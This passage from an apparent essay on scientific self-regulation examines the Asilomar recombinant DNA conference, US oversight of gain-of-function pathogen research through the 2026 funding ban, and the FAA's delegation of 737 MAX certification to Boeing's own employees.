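Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, attributed the public's trust to the warning having come from the scientists with the most to lose by giving it. This is better evidence of good faith than a famous name. Anyone can promise to be careful, but a laboratory makes a real sacrifice when it stops its best experiments while its rivals might carry on.

Outsiders did not have all the facts, though. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) reports that Berg was horrified to learn, a few weeks before the meeting, that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly applied for a patent on a key technique. The patent probably earned Stanford more than $100 million. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out in time, the whole effort would have looked like a get-rich-quick scheme. There is no sign that the patent influenced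 the rules, but the episode shows how much the public's confidence depended on what people happened to know.

The threat of losing funding also strongly reinforced scientists' good faith. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* credits scientists' sense of professional obligation, but adds that the NIH funded the vast majority of the projects and could withhold its money. A grant holder could lose the grant for breaking a rule even if nobody got hurt, whereas the threat to reputation depended on an accident.

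The NIH still had to find out about violations. The field's small size helped, since very few people did this work in 1975, as the microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025). Academic scientists also get credit for a discovery only by publishing how they made it, so a laboratory that ran a forbidden experiment would have had to keep the result quiet or reveal the violation by publishing it.

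The scientists wrote their rules under the threat of legislation. Cobb writes that the participants accepted restrictions because they feared the federal government would impose harsher ones. Companies did not need NIH grants but still followed the Guidelines, according to Grace more rigorously than most universities. They had money to spend on safety and good reasons to avoid trouble.

By the definitions used here, this was only partly self-governance. Scientists wrote the rules and sat on the committees that applied them, but an agency that no single laboratory controlled could cut off their funding. That agency was far from neutral, since it also promoted the research and did some of it in its own laboratories. Kennedy's commission would have separated overseeing the research from promoting and conducting it.

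### Did the meeting make anyone safer?

The dangers the scientists feared turned out to be close to non-existent, so Grace concludes that the meeting probably did not avert any. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known in 1975 that the dangers were so small.

Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without a documented hazard to public health. That record is far better than the ones discussed earlier. If scientists had done 300 million experiments, the 3/*n* rule puts the chance of a documented hazard below about one in 100 million per experiment, at least for the kinds of experiment they ran.

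But the clean record is evidence about the technique and almost no evidence about the scientists. If the technique is harmless, careless scientists would have had the same record as careful ones.

Grace asks instead how the arrangement would have performed if the danger had been real. In one version of her question, everything looks the same to the scientists but the organisms are much more harmful. The containment rules would have helped somewhat. They improved laboratory safety in general, which Berg and the geneticist George Church both count among Asilomar's most important results. But the specially weakened bacteria proved hardier than their designers believed.

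How much the rules would have helped depends on the size of the harm. Grace gives an example in which organisms escape about once a month and precautions halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the precautions halve the harm. If it would destroy civilisation, they only raise the average wait from one month to two, so precautions that are good enough for ordinary accidents may be almost worthless against an accident that can happen only once.

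In Grace's other version, the experiments look much more dangerous, and she is unsure whether the scientists would have given them up for good. There are reasons to doubt it. Many participants wanted above all to avoid outside regulation and get back to work, and a sizeable minority thought that nobody should ever restrict science. Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer, another of the organisers, all noticed that people could see the risks in everyone's experiments except their own. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his own worries if his work had been at stake. The scientists paused for seven months and then held a conference, which doesn't show that they could have abandoned a large part of their field.

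### Who chose the questions

In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) give the most favourable reading of the first NIH Guidelines. They see four decades of successful self-regulation, which they credit to the researchers' willingness to pause, concern for public health, and openness to other disciplines, the press and the public. In their view, scientists have never matched that openness since. They concede that more recent events, including accidents in 2014 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, seem to suggest that scientists cannot regulate themselves.

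J. Benjamin Hurlbut and his co-authors disagreed in *Science* in 2025. In an excerpt published by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that letting scientists govern themselves may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but has eventually produced "reactive distrust". *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) surveys a large literature with a similar complaint, that the people who stood to gain from the technology decided which of its risks were worth discussing, and everyone else could only react to their decisions.

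Berg's defence of the narrow agenda is partly reasonable. The scientists had three days and experiments waiting, and gene therapy and modified crops were still far off. He and Baltimore believed the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. But the weapons question was less remote than it seemed. The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved. A debate was unlikely to make them confess, but leaving the subject out gave the false impression that laboratory accidents were the main danger.

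The critics are right that the public had no part in choosing the questions, but their claim about distrust is harder to prove. Blue and Hogan point out that scientists' assurances about containment did little to calm the fight over genetically modified food in the 1990s, but people might have distrusted those crops even without Asilomar. Berg's claim that the meeting won the public's trust also has problems, since Fredrickson describes half a decade of recriminations after it, with angry town meetings and attempts to stop the research in court. The hearings in Cambridge, and the years in which nothing went wrong, may have done as much to build trust as the vote at Asilomar.

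Even on the favourable reading, Asilomar is a good argument only for having specialists write the rules. They wrote workable rules quickly and relaxed them when the evidence justified it. But NIH funding and the threat of legislation backed those rules, and nobody has seen how they would have fared without that backing.

### Attempts to repeat it

Veterans of the 1975 Asilomar conference were among the first to doubt that it could be repeated. Many of the original organisers attended a follow-up meeting in 2000, where participants agreed that the model no longer fitted because opinions had become too polarised and commercial interests too strong. In 2015 Berg helped to organise a similar meeting on editing the genes of human embryos, but three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui went ahead with such editing anyway.

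In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, met at Asilomar and named a set of 23 voluntary principles on AI after it. Berg pointed out that most of the recombinant DNA researchers in the 1970s worked in public institutions and could meet and speak freely. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* contrasts this with AI, where most researchers work for companies that guard their methods. Berg did not draw this contrast himself, but he did warn that economic self-interest affects many newer disputes. The difference also matters for enforcement, because a company that trains models with its own money has no grant to lose and can profit from a result without publishing its methods.

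About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, this time including social scientists, activists, artists and members of Indigenous groups. They discussed subjects from AI in biology to "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules, against which people might have no defence. They reached no common conclusion but published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only a tenth of attendees. More than 100 researchers endorsed an entreaty on AI and biological data, and Bloomfield, Black and colleagues took it up in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026).

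The wider guest list answered one of the main criticisms of 1975, but it had drawbacks. *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (Making Science Public, 2026) points out that the scientists of 1975 had made a commitment of their own, which the NIH could turn into a rule. An entreaty asks someone else to act, so it gives a regulator no commitment to enforce. The organisers had also hoped for a debate on "gain of function" research, in which virologists study how dangerous a natural virus might become, sometimes by making it more dangerous, but Cobb reports that there was little talk of it.

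## Pathogen research at leading laboratories

H5N1 bird flu is dangerous, unlike the recombinant bacteria that worried the scientists at Asilomar, which turned out to be close to harmless. People seldom catch it, and almost never from one another, yet by early 2012 it had killed 59% of those with known infections. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison altered the virus so that it spread more easily between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could evolve into a pandemic virus and what the warning signs would be. Fouchier told the journal *Science* that he had made "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to The Intercept's *Lab That Created Risky Avian Flu Had “Unacceptable” Biosafety Protocols* (2022).

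### The biosecurity board changes its mind

Critics feared that the virus might escape and that published details might help someone make it as a weapon. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts, whether the work should be published. By then the experiments were over and both papers were with journals. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods. Its members called this advice unprecedented in the life sciences, in a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The government could only ask the authors and editors to follow the advice.

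In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers announced that they would suspend the disputed experiments for 60 days. Their letter, quoted in Popular Science's *A New Moratorium on Research Into Engineered Avian Flu*, addressed the risk of an escape by assuring the public that "highly trained and responsible personnel" had done the work in secure facilities under appropriate oversight. Readers of the letter could not check this assurance, though it may well have been true.

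NIH also defended the research, which it had funded at both laboratories through Anthony Fauci's institute. Fauci, NIH director Francis Collins and another senior colleague argued in a newspaper article that knowing which mutations to look for could help officials spot a dangerous strain months sooner and start on a vaccine earlier. They conceded that a pandemic virus might arise in ways that no laboratory had predicted, and that nobody knew whether the altered virus would behave in people as it did in ferrets. Physics Today's *New York Times, Washington Post examine science’s bird flu dilemma* (2012) quotes the article at length.

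In February, Fouchier and Kawaoka presented new data at a World Health Organization meeting. According to MDedge, Fauci then called on the board to reconsider its decision. The board met again on 29 and 30 March, read revised versions of both papers and reversed its decision. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some corrections.

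The majority had concluded that the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the research in the near future, partly because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the results could improve surveillance, and that withholding them might damage cooperation with the countries where H5N1 was circulating. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data showed that his altered viruses did spread through the air and seemed as dangerous as the natural strain. They also doubted the benefit to surveillance, because existing systems were too poor to catch a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread.

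The board found that both teams had worked under "rigorous biosafety conditions". It had better evidence than their reputations, because inspectors from the Select Agent Program, the federal scheme for laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens, periodically visited both kinds of facility. Although the laboratories had met the existing standards, the board was unsure whether those standards were strict enough for viruses with greatly altered properties. It said such viruses might need different precautions and advised a review of the rules.

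One of the dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, charged in a leaked letter to NIH that government officials had picked the agenda and speakers to get a reversal, as reported in CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. David Relman, another dissenter, told CTV News that the issues in the letter were "legitimate and deserving of serious attention". The majority, two thirds of a committee of outside experts, had seen new evidence and may still have been right. But the agency whose research was under review had helped decide what the reviewers would hear, so outsiders could not tell how much of the change was due to the data.

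At a workshop later that year, Fauci argued that in NIH's decades of funding research with possible harmful uses, nobody had later judged that it should not have funded or published the work. That record depends on who was judging and how often they looked, and he acknowledged that the biosecurity board had reviewed such research only a few times. He agreed that people with no stake in the research should take part in decisions about it, but he wanted most of the oversight to happen inside universities, with the national board reserved for cases that required an outside body.

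Ann Arvin, Stanford's dean of research, told the same workshop that universities would find this hard because their biosafety committees knew how to make an experiment safe to perform but had no training in estimating how somebody might misuse the result. Committee members might also know little about a particular virus. According to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, she observed that an institution's expert is often the person proposing the research. She added that researchers who tell the public that future harm is hard to judge may appear self-serving, even when they are right.

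### Two accidents in Madison

The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year. In July 2012 Fauci urged researchers to prolong it until they had won over the public. Zielinska's *H5N1 Moratorium Extended* quotes his warning that otherwise "you will unquestionably lose the battle for public support". The scientists ended the pause in early 2013, arguing that the benefits outweighed the risks in laboratories with enhanced level 3 containment, one step below the highest of the four biosafety levels. Kawaoka showed journalists around his laboratory and explained its precautions, and a biosafety official at the university gave a televised talk to dispel what she called myths about oversight.

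In November 2013 Kawaoka's laboratory had two accidents within a week. A researcher dropped a plate and splashed a modified H5N1 virus on his protective suit, and another pricked his finger with a needle while handling a different modified strain. Both accidents carried a low risk of infection, because people normally catch flu by breathing it in. The university gave the researcher with the needle injury antiviral medicine, moved his family to a hotel and had him stay at home for a week. Its biosafety officer described this to NIH as "an exceptional response".

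NIH officials disagreed, and their questions revealed that the university planned to quarantine researchers at home after any exposure to modified H5N1, however high the risk. Earlier that year, Kawaoka had told NIH that he had a "designated quarantine apartment" available for high-risk cases. The university later attributed the discrepancy to a misunderstanding between him and its administrators. NIH also found that the researcher had been using the needle for a task that the laboratory's own procedures did not allow, and that the other researcher's protective clothing had left skin bare at the ankles. When NIH objected to the bare skin, university officials replied that Select Agent inspectors had raised no such concern during a recent inspection. NIH then asked the Select Agent Program, whose staff agreed that bare skin was unacceptable.

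The dispute lasted six weeks. NIH threatened to suspend or end the grant, and the university rewrote its rules to send anyone with a high-risk exposure to a hospital isolation room. A new training slide gave staff two instructions that are awkward to follow together: they "cannot have more accidents", and they must report even the most minor ones.

The university told The Intercept that neither strain was known to spread between mammals, and that its influenza institute had never put public health at risk. Rebecca Moritz, who worked in its biosafety office at the time, called Kawaoka one of the most compliant researchers she had worked with, and thought NIH had overreacted because of the political controversy. She may be right about both. Even a conscientious laboratory can drop a plate, so these accidents are weak evidence of carelessness. The quarantine plan is more troubling, because a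 famous scientist had assured his funder, apparently in good faith, of a safeguard that did not exist. NIH discovered the error only after an accident prompted its staff to ask.

The public learned of one accident 18 months after it happened and of the other only in 2021. During much of that time, officials were deciding how to oversee this kind of research.

### Anthrax, flu and smallpox in 2014

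The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, handled dangerous pathogens and also helped to regulate others who did, through the Select Agent Program. In June 2014 a CDC laboratory specialising in bioterrorism response was testing a faster way to detect anthrax. Staff treated the bacteria to kill them, saw no growth on a test plate after 24 hours, and sent samples to laboratories with lighter protection. Eight days after the transfer, a scientist noticed bacteria growing on the plate.

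CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, told Congress in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident* that the agency had recommended antibiotics for 81 staff who might have come into contact with live anthrax. Further work showed that only about half of them could have been exposed, and that the samples were probably dead when they left the laboratory. Nobody fell ill, but the laboratory had used an unapproved method to kill the bacteria, chosen a virulent strain when a milder one would have worked, and begun without a written plan reviewed by senior scientists.

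The second incident had happened earlier, but news of it took longer to reach Frieden. In March 2014, CDC's influenza laboratory contaminated a mild bird flu sample with deadly H5N1 and shipped it to a high-containment laboratory at the Department of Agriculture. Scientists there discovered the contamination in May and told the CDC laboratory. CDC's leadership did not hear about it for another six weeks. Asked why, Frieden said "I can think of no valid explanation", according to ISHN's *CDC chief on recent lab incidents* (2014).

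Frieden found this incident the most distressing because it had happened in "a superb laboratory", which suggested to him that he needed to look at the safety culture of every CDC laboratory. He thought it had endangered no one, since staff had worn respirators in an enhanced containment facility. Anthrax terrifies most people, but he guessed that somebody who works with it every day for years "can get a little careless". If he was right, long experience can make a laboratory's staff less careful, even though it is usually a reason to trust them.

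CDC had received earlier warnings. The same bioterrorism laboratory had sent live anthrax to two other laboratories in 2006. Another CDC laboratory had shipped live botulism bacteria that year, and in 2009 the agency learned that the *Brucella* it had sent to outside laboratories as a vaccine strain was a different strain. CDC corrected the particular fault after each incident. The bioterrorism laboratory adopted a procedure in 2006 that would have prevented the 2014 incident, but applied it to only one type of specimen. Frieden told Congress that "the broader pattern of inadequate laboratory safety was not addressed effectively".

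Frieden closed the anthrax laboratory, stopped all shipments of biological material from CDC's high-containment laboratories and promised an outside advisory committee. Inspectors from the Department of Agriculture spent two weeks investigating, because CDC could not properly regulate itself. He welcomed the accountability of an outside inspection. But the inspectors arrived after the accident, and other scientists at the department had caught the H5N1 mix-up because they had ordered a sample and examined it.

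That July, workers found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus, dated 10 February 1954, in a storage room on the NIH campus in Maryland. When CDC tested them, virus from two of the vials grew. International agreements allow only two laboratories in the world to keep smallpox, one at CDC in Atlanta and one in Russia, so the vials should have been sent to one of them or destroyed decades earlier. Frieden said that whoever made the vials had meant no harm, and blamed poor inventory control. Nobody at NIH knew it had any smallpox, so it could have truthfully reported no smallpox accidents for all those years.

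### Live anthrax by post

The US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah supplied anthrax spores that were meant to be dead to laboratories developing detectors and other defences. In May 2015 a private company in Maryland found that spores from Dugway were still alive. The Department of Defense traced earlier shipments and found that Dugway had been sending live spores for more than a decade. By July investigators had counted 86 recipient laboratories in 20 states, Washington, D.C., and seven foreign countries. The count later rose to 194, in all 50 states and nine foreign countries, when they included laboratories that had received material second-hand.

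The numbers of live spores were low, and nobody is known to have become ill. Dugway had tested its batches before shipping them, but the tests were not sensitive enough. About half of the supposedly dead batches still in its stores turned out to contain live spores. For years, Dugway's staff had reasonably taken repeated reassuring test results as proof that their method worked. Customers relied on Dugway's name and certificates, and most had no reason to repeat the test.

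### A pause, then a review that few projects reached

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new gain-of-function research that might make influenza or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more dangerous, and began a lengthy review. Scientific American thought the pause overdue, because that summer's mishaps had shown that accidents happen "in even the best facilities". It also pointed out that most pathogens in such laboratories do not spread easily, so an accident mainly threatens the staff, but a flu virus modified to be more transmissible could threaten everyone else.

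The pause ended in late 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, adopted a framework called P3CO. Under it, a project that scientists could reasonably expect to create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen needed the department's review before it received funding. But the department reviewed a project only if the agency that wanted to fund it decided that the framework applied and referred it for review.

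By late 2022 the department had reviewed only three projects. *The Washington Post* had searched NIH's grants and found eight that seemed to need review. That October, NIH alleged that Boston University scientists should have sought approval before making a hybrid of the virus that causes COVID-19. Other scientists replied that the guidance did not make clear when they had to. The newspaper may have overcounted, and three reviews in five years could also mean that few scientists were proposing such work. Outsiders could not tell whether the department had reviewed too few projects, because they could not see how the agencies had decided that the others did not need review.

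The earlier pause had a similar weakness. In 2016 officials at Fauci's institute noticed that the pause might cover a proposal from EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that worked on bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The Intercept has reported that the officials let EcoHealth draft an unusual rule to govern its own work, rather than insisting on safer experiments.

After the government confirmed that it was again funding two groups working on bird flu, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby of the Center for Health Security objected in 2019 that risky work had resumed quietly when the public should have known about it, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Transparency needed around potentially dangerous experiments on deadly viruses*.

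The COVID-19 pandemic raised the stakes of this debate because some people believe it began with a laboratory accident in Wuhan, as The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* notes. Others think the virus passed to people from animals, and the question remains unsettled.

### Reviewing work that one wants done

Critics of the American system mainly object that the reviewers usually want the research to go ahead. NIH still oversees the safety of research that it funds and promotes, as it did in the 1970s. A university that gains money and prestige from a large grant also appoints the committee that reviews the grant holder's plans. These interests can affect decisions even if nobody is corrupt. A reviewer who is unsure whether a rule covers an experiment will find it easier to decide that it doesn't if applying the rule would delay a colleague or embarrass an employer.

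The best evidence comes from NIH's own files. The Intercept and two researchers, Edward Hammond and Lynn Klotz, obtained more than 5,500 pages of accident reports and correspondence from 2004 to 2021, which describe hundreds of accidents, including animal bites, needle injuries, equipment failures and some infections. NIH often replied with a short email of thanks and occasionally asked for changes. The Intercept found only one case, the dispute with Wisconsin, in which NIH had threatened to withhold money. Jessica Tucker, a senior official in the NIH office responsible, said, "We want to be cautious about when we use that stick." A spokesman added that helping institutions to comply had worked well. That may be true, and institutions may report more accidents to a milder regulator, but NIH's leniency is also what one would expect from an agency that doesn't want to lose the research.

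NIH's rules entitle the public to request the minutes of local biosafety committees. In 2004 Hammond's organisation, the Sunshine Project, requested them from several hundred committees. Some refused or sent pages with most of the text blacked out, and others had nothing to send because they had hardly met. Texas A&M University had a biosafety committee throughout this period, but Hammond later found through a public records request that a worker there had caught brucellosis in the laboratory in 2006 and that the university had not reported the infection as the law required. CDC halted the university's work with the most dangerous pathogens in 2007, and the university later paid a $1 million penalty.

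These findings do not show that most committees are useless, since a group looking for evidence of secrecy will publicise the worst replies. NIH has also required committees to post new minutes online since June 2025. But for decades an institution could satisfy the rule with a committee that existed in name only, and outsiders entitled to its records had to be persistent to get them.

A separate regulator would remove some of these conflicts. Canada regulates pathogen research centrally, whereas the rules for American laboratories vary with the pathogen and the source of funding. Rocco Casagrande, whose firm has advised NIH on the risks of gain-of-function research, complained to The Intercept that NIH might respond to one accident with "guns blazing" and hardly react to another. This inconsistency also hurts careful laboratories, because they cannot tell beforehand what NIH will accept.

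### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that combined the rules for dual-use research with those for dangerous pandemic pathogens and covered many more microbes. Researchers would first decide whether their work fell under the policy, their institutions would check that decision, and the funding agency would make the final one. Universities and biosafety officers worried about the wider scope. COGR, an association of research universities, and the biosafety officers' professional body jointly raised questions and concerns with the government.

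In Senate testimony, Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official, described two decades of such policies as reactions to whatever threat was obvious at the time. She also said they were not made hastily, since each had taken years of consultation. But slow policymaking delayed oversight. Fouchier and Kawaoka finished their experiments before the US had any specific rule for them, and the 2024 policy arrived some thirteen years later.

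The policy barely took effect. On 5 May 2025, a day before institutions had to comply, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. In a notice reproduced by the University of Maine, NIH said it would end support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight and suspend it elsewhere. It also told all its grant holders to review their current research.

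### The 2026 ban

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came almost a year late, on 28 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, or changes it in certain other ways, if the result could seriously damage society. The quality of the laboratory no longer affects whether the government will fund such work. The virologist and critic Simon Wain-Hobson notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the ban covers experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka.

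Research that only might have such results can still get money, but it must pass several checks:

- The lead researcher states in writing whether the project could be dangerous.
- If it could be, a committee at the researcher's institution, with at least five expert members, helps to weigh the risks and write a safety plan.
- A single national board examines the plan and makes a recommendation to the funding agency, ideally within 90 days.
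- If the work later seems to have become dangerous, the researcher must stop at once and tell the institution and the funder within 24 hours.

The national board is a real change from P3CO because a single body now handles every agency's cases. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report on its recommendations every year. But the funding agencies set it up and still make the final decision. The institution also chooses its own committee, which the policy encourages but does not require to include local residents.

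The process still starts with the researcher, who may honestly fail to see a danger in a project they care about. To catch mistakes and lies, funding agencies must review researchers' statements about the projects under consideration. The board may also audit up to 25% of the statements that declare a project safe. A researcher or institution that makes a false statement, or fails to recognise and report dangerous work, can lose up to five years of federal funding.

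Suppose a laboratory receives $2 million a year from the government, and an audit would always expose a false statement. A five-year funding ban would cost it $10 million. If the board audits a quarter of the statements, lying costs the laboratory $2.5 million on average, which is more than many grants are worth. If the board audits only 1%, which the policy also permits, the expected cost falls to $100,000. In either case, the laboratory can lose its funding even if nobody was hurt, as grant holders could in the 1970s.

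The ban applies only to federally funded research, and according to its text, stopping privately funded work would take further legislation. In mid-November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described private research as a matter for a government working group to explore. However, institutions that take federal money must report any such research they do with other funds. Purely computational work is also mostly exempt, including the use of AI to design organisms that nobody has made. A group of officials will monitor it instead, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

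Agencies have until January 2027 to finish their own instructions. The 2025 suspension continues until both those instructions and the national board are in place. Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the wording is too vague for them to know which studies the government will support, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Researchers who guess wrong face a five-year ban, so they may avoid useful work that nobody meant to prohibit.

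### What the researchers say

Virologists' strongest objection to the new policy is that the public would lose the benefits of the research. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued for investing in better facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research to detect, prevent, and treat illness", as quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar objections from other infectious disease experts. The policy exempts the development of essential vaccines and drugs, but a scientist may not know in advance which experiment will lead to one.

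Experts disagree about how much the public would lose if such experiments were restricted. In 2012 the biosecurity board's majority and minority disagreed about whether health officials could use the two papers under review. Wain-Hobson told The Intercept that some experiments should not be done, and that restricting them would not affect the rest of science because they make up a small part of it. His argument is strongest for work whose benefits depend on surveillance that doesn't yet exist, and weaker for experiments that show whether a drug will keep working against a changing virus.

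Researchers also worry about the burden of review, with good reason. A committee that spends its meetings on harmless experiments has less time for dangerous ones, and Arvin warned in 2012 that universities needed more resources and realistic demands. This is a reason to sort experiments by risk, which even strict regulators can accept.

Scientists also point out that laboratory accidents very rarely infect anyone outside. The accidents at CDC, Dugway and Wisconsin made nobody ill, and in several of them a second layer of protection worked. But in 2004 two researchers at a Beijing laboratory caught SARS at work, and the resulting outbreak grew to nine cases and killed one researcher's mother.

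NIH's files cover only 18 years of American laboratory accidents. Even if none of those accidents had infected anyone outside a laboratory, the 3/*n* rule would allow a yearly chance of such an infection of up to about 17%. Most of the accidents also involved microbes that do not spread easily between people, so they are weak evidence about viruses that do. The files are also incomplete because they depend on people reporting their own accidents. The Intercept reported that in 2016 a student at Washington University in St. Louis had an accident with a needle while working with chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, and told her supervisor only after she became sick. An expert described the chance of her passing it on as very small but not zero.

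### Opening the committees' files

In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace the Guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. The draft, published in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would cover natural pathogens and toxins as well as engineered organisms, at any institution that receives NIH money. Each institution would still appoint its own biosafety committee, but at least two members would have to come from outside the institution, and no member could help approve a project in which they had a stake.

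The draft would also reduce the burden on institutions. A comparison by NIH (2026) shows that a single committee member could approve several classes of low-risk experiment, and that institutions would no longer have to report minor accidents to NIH. In return, they would have to post every accident report on a public website, including the minor ones. At present, people have to file a freedom-of-information request to read the reports, as The Intercept did to learn what had happened in Madison.

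## Boeing and the right to certify its own aircraft

Universities appoint the committees that review their own scientists' pathogen research. American aviation goes further, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees make official safety decisions on the agency's behalf. This practice is called delegation. American Machinist's *FAA Allowing Boeing to Certify 737s, 787s* dates Boeing's delegated authority to 1956, when the FAA's predecessor was short of resources.

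### Who checks an airliner

An airliner needs several approvals. A type certificate means the design meets the safety rules, and a production certificate means the factory can build that design reliably. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Boeing has had serious trouble with both design and production, and a check on one can easily miss a fault in the other.

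Since 2009 the FAA has delegated work to manufacturers mainly through its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. A company in the programme runs a unit of its own employees who test and inspect aircraft, approve parts of designs and issue certificates for the FAA. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, it had about 1,500 of these employees, who were called authorised representatives. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020, p. 65).

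Boeing paid and supervised its representatives (page 67). Before ODA, the FAA had appointed individual engineers, who dealt directly with a contact at the agency. Under ODA, Boeing could choose representatives with little FAA involvement because of its long experience of delegation, and they dealt with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers. An engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that under the old one "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" for failing to decide as the FAA would, and said that this check no longer existed.

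The FAA had practical reasons to rely on Boeing. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, a blog post that defends delegation, puts the FAA's certification engineers at roughly 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 or more. To repeat all of Boeing's work, the government would need an organization the size of Boeing. The industry's safety record was also excellent. US airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year from 2010 to 2018, and one passenger was killed in that period.

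The FAA meant to delegate routine, low-risk work and certify new or safety-critical features itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks (page 60).

### The software that pushed the nose down

The MAX was an update of an aircraft the FAA had first certified in 1967, and Boeing was rushing to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed the nose pointing too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors of this kind.

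On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. The two crashes killed 346 people (House committee report, p. 5).

The Lion Air aircraft had malfunctioned in the same way the day before it crashed. A third pilot riding in the flight deck recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the tail surface. The captain then left this out of the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know. Pilots could survive the fault if they knew what to do, but Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed.

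Boeing also did not class MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny from the FAA (page 13). At a meeting in June 2013, employees agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. The minutes record a concern that presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's authorised representatives agreed to the plan.

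Training mattered to Boeing because it had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each MAX if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

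### What Boeing's representatives knew

The House committee describes the representatives' failures to inform the FAA (pp. 70–71). The most serious concerned a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. He found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four representatives knew of it. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

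In 2016 a representative raised concerns within Boeing, asking what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data, both of which happened in the crashes. His colleagues discounted the concerns, and the FAA never heard about them. When another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", except that a pilot countering MCAS could end up with the aircraft badly out of trim.

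The following year, Boeing discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed was inoperative on more than 80% of the MAX fleet. A representative accepted a plan to delay the repair until 2020. Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert by the time of the Lion Air crash.

The FAA did not require its representatives to pass on every safety concern, so some of this silence broke no rule. Fear probably played a part too. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

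Boeing had strong reason to protect its reputation. View from the Wing puts the eventual cost of the company's failures at tens of billions of dollars. But the precaution inequality implies that the prospect of even an enormous loss has little influence on people who think an accident is very unlikely, and the engineers who dismissed the warnings in 2016 seem to have thought it was.

### The regulator's share of the blame

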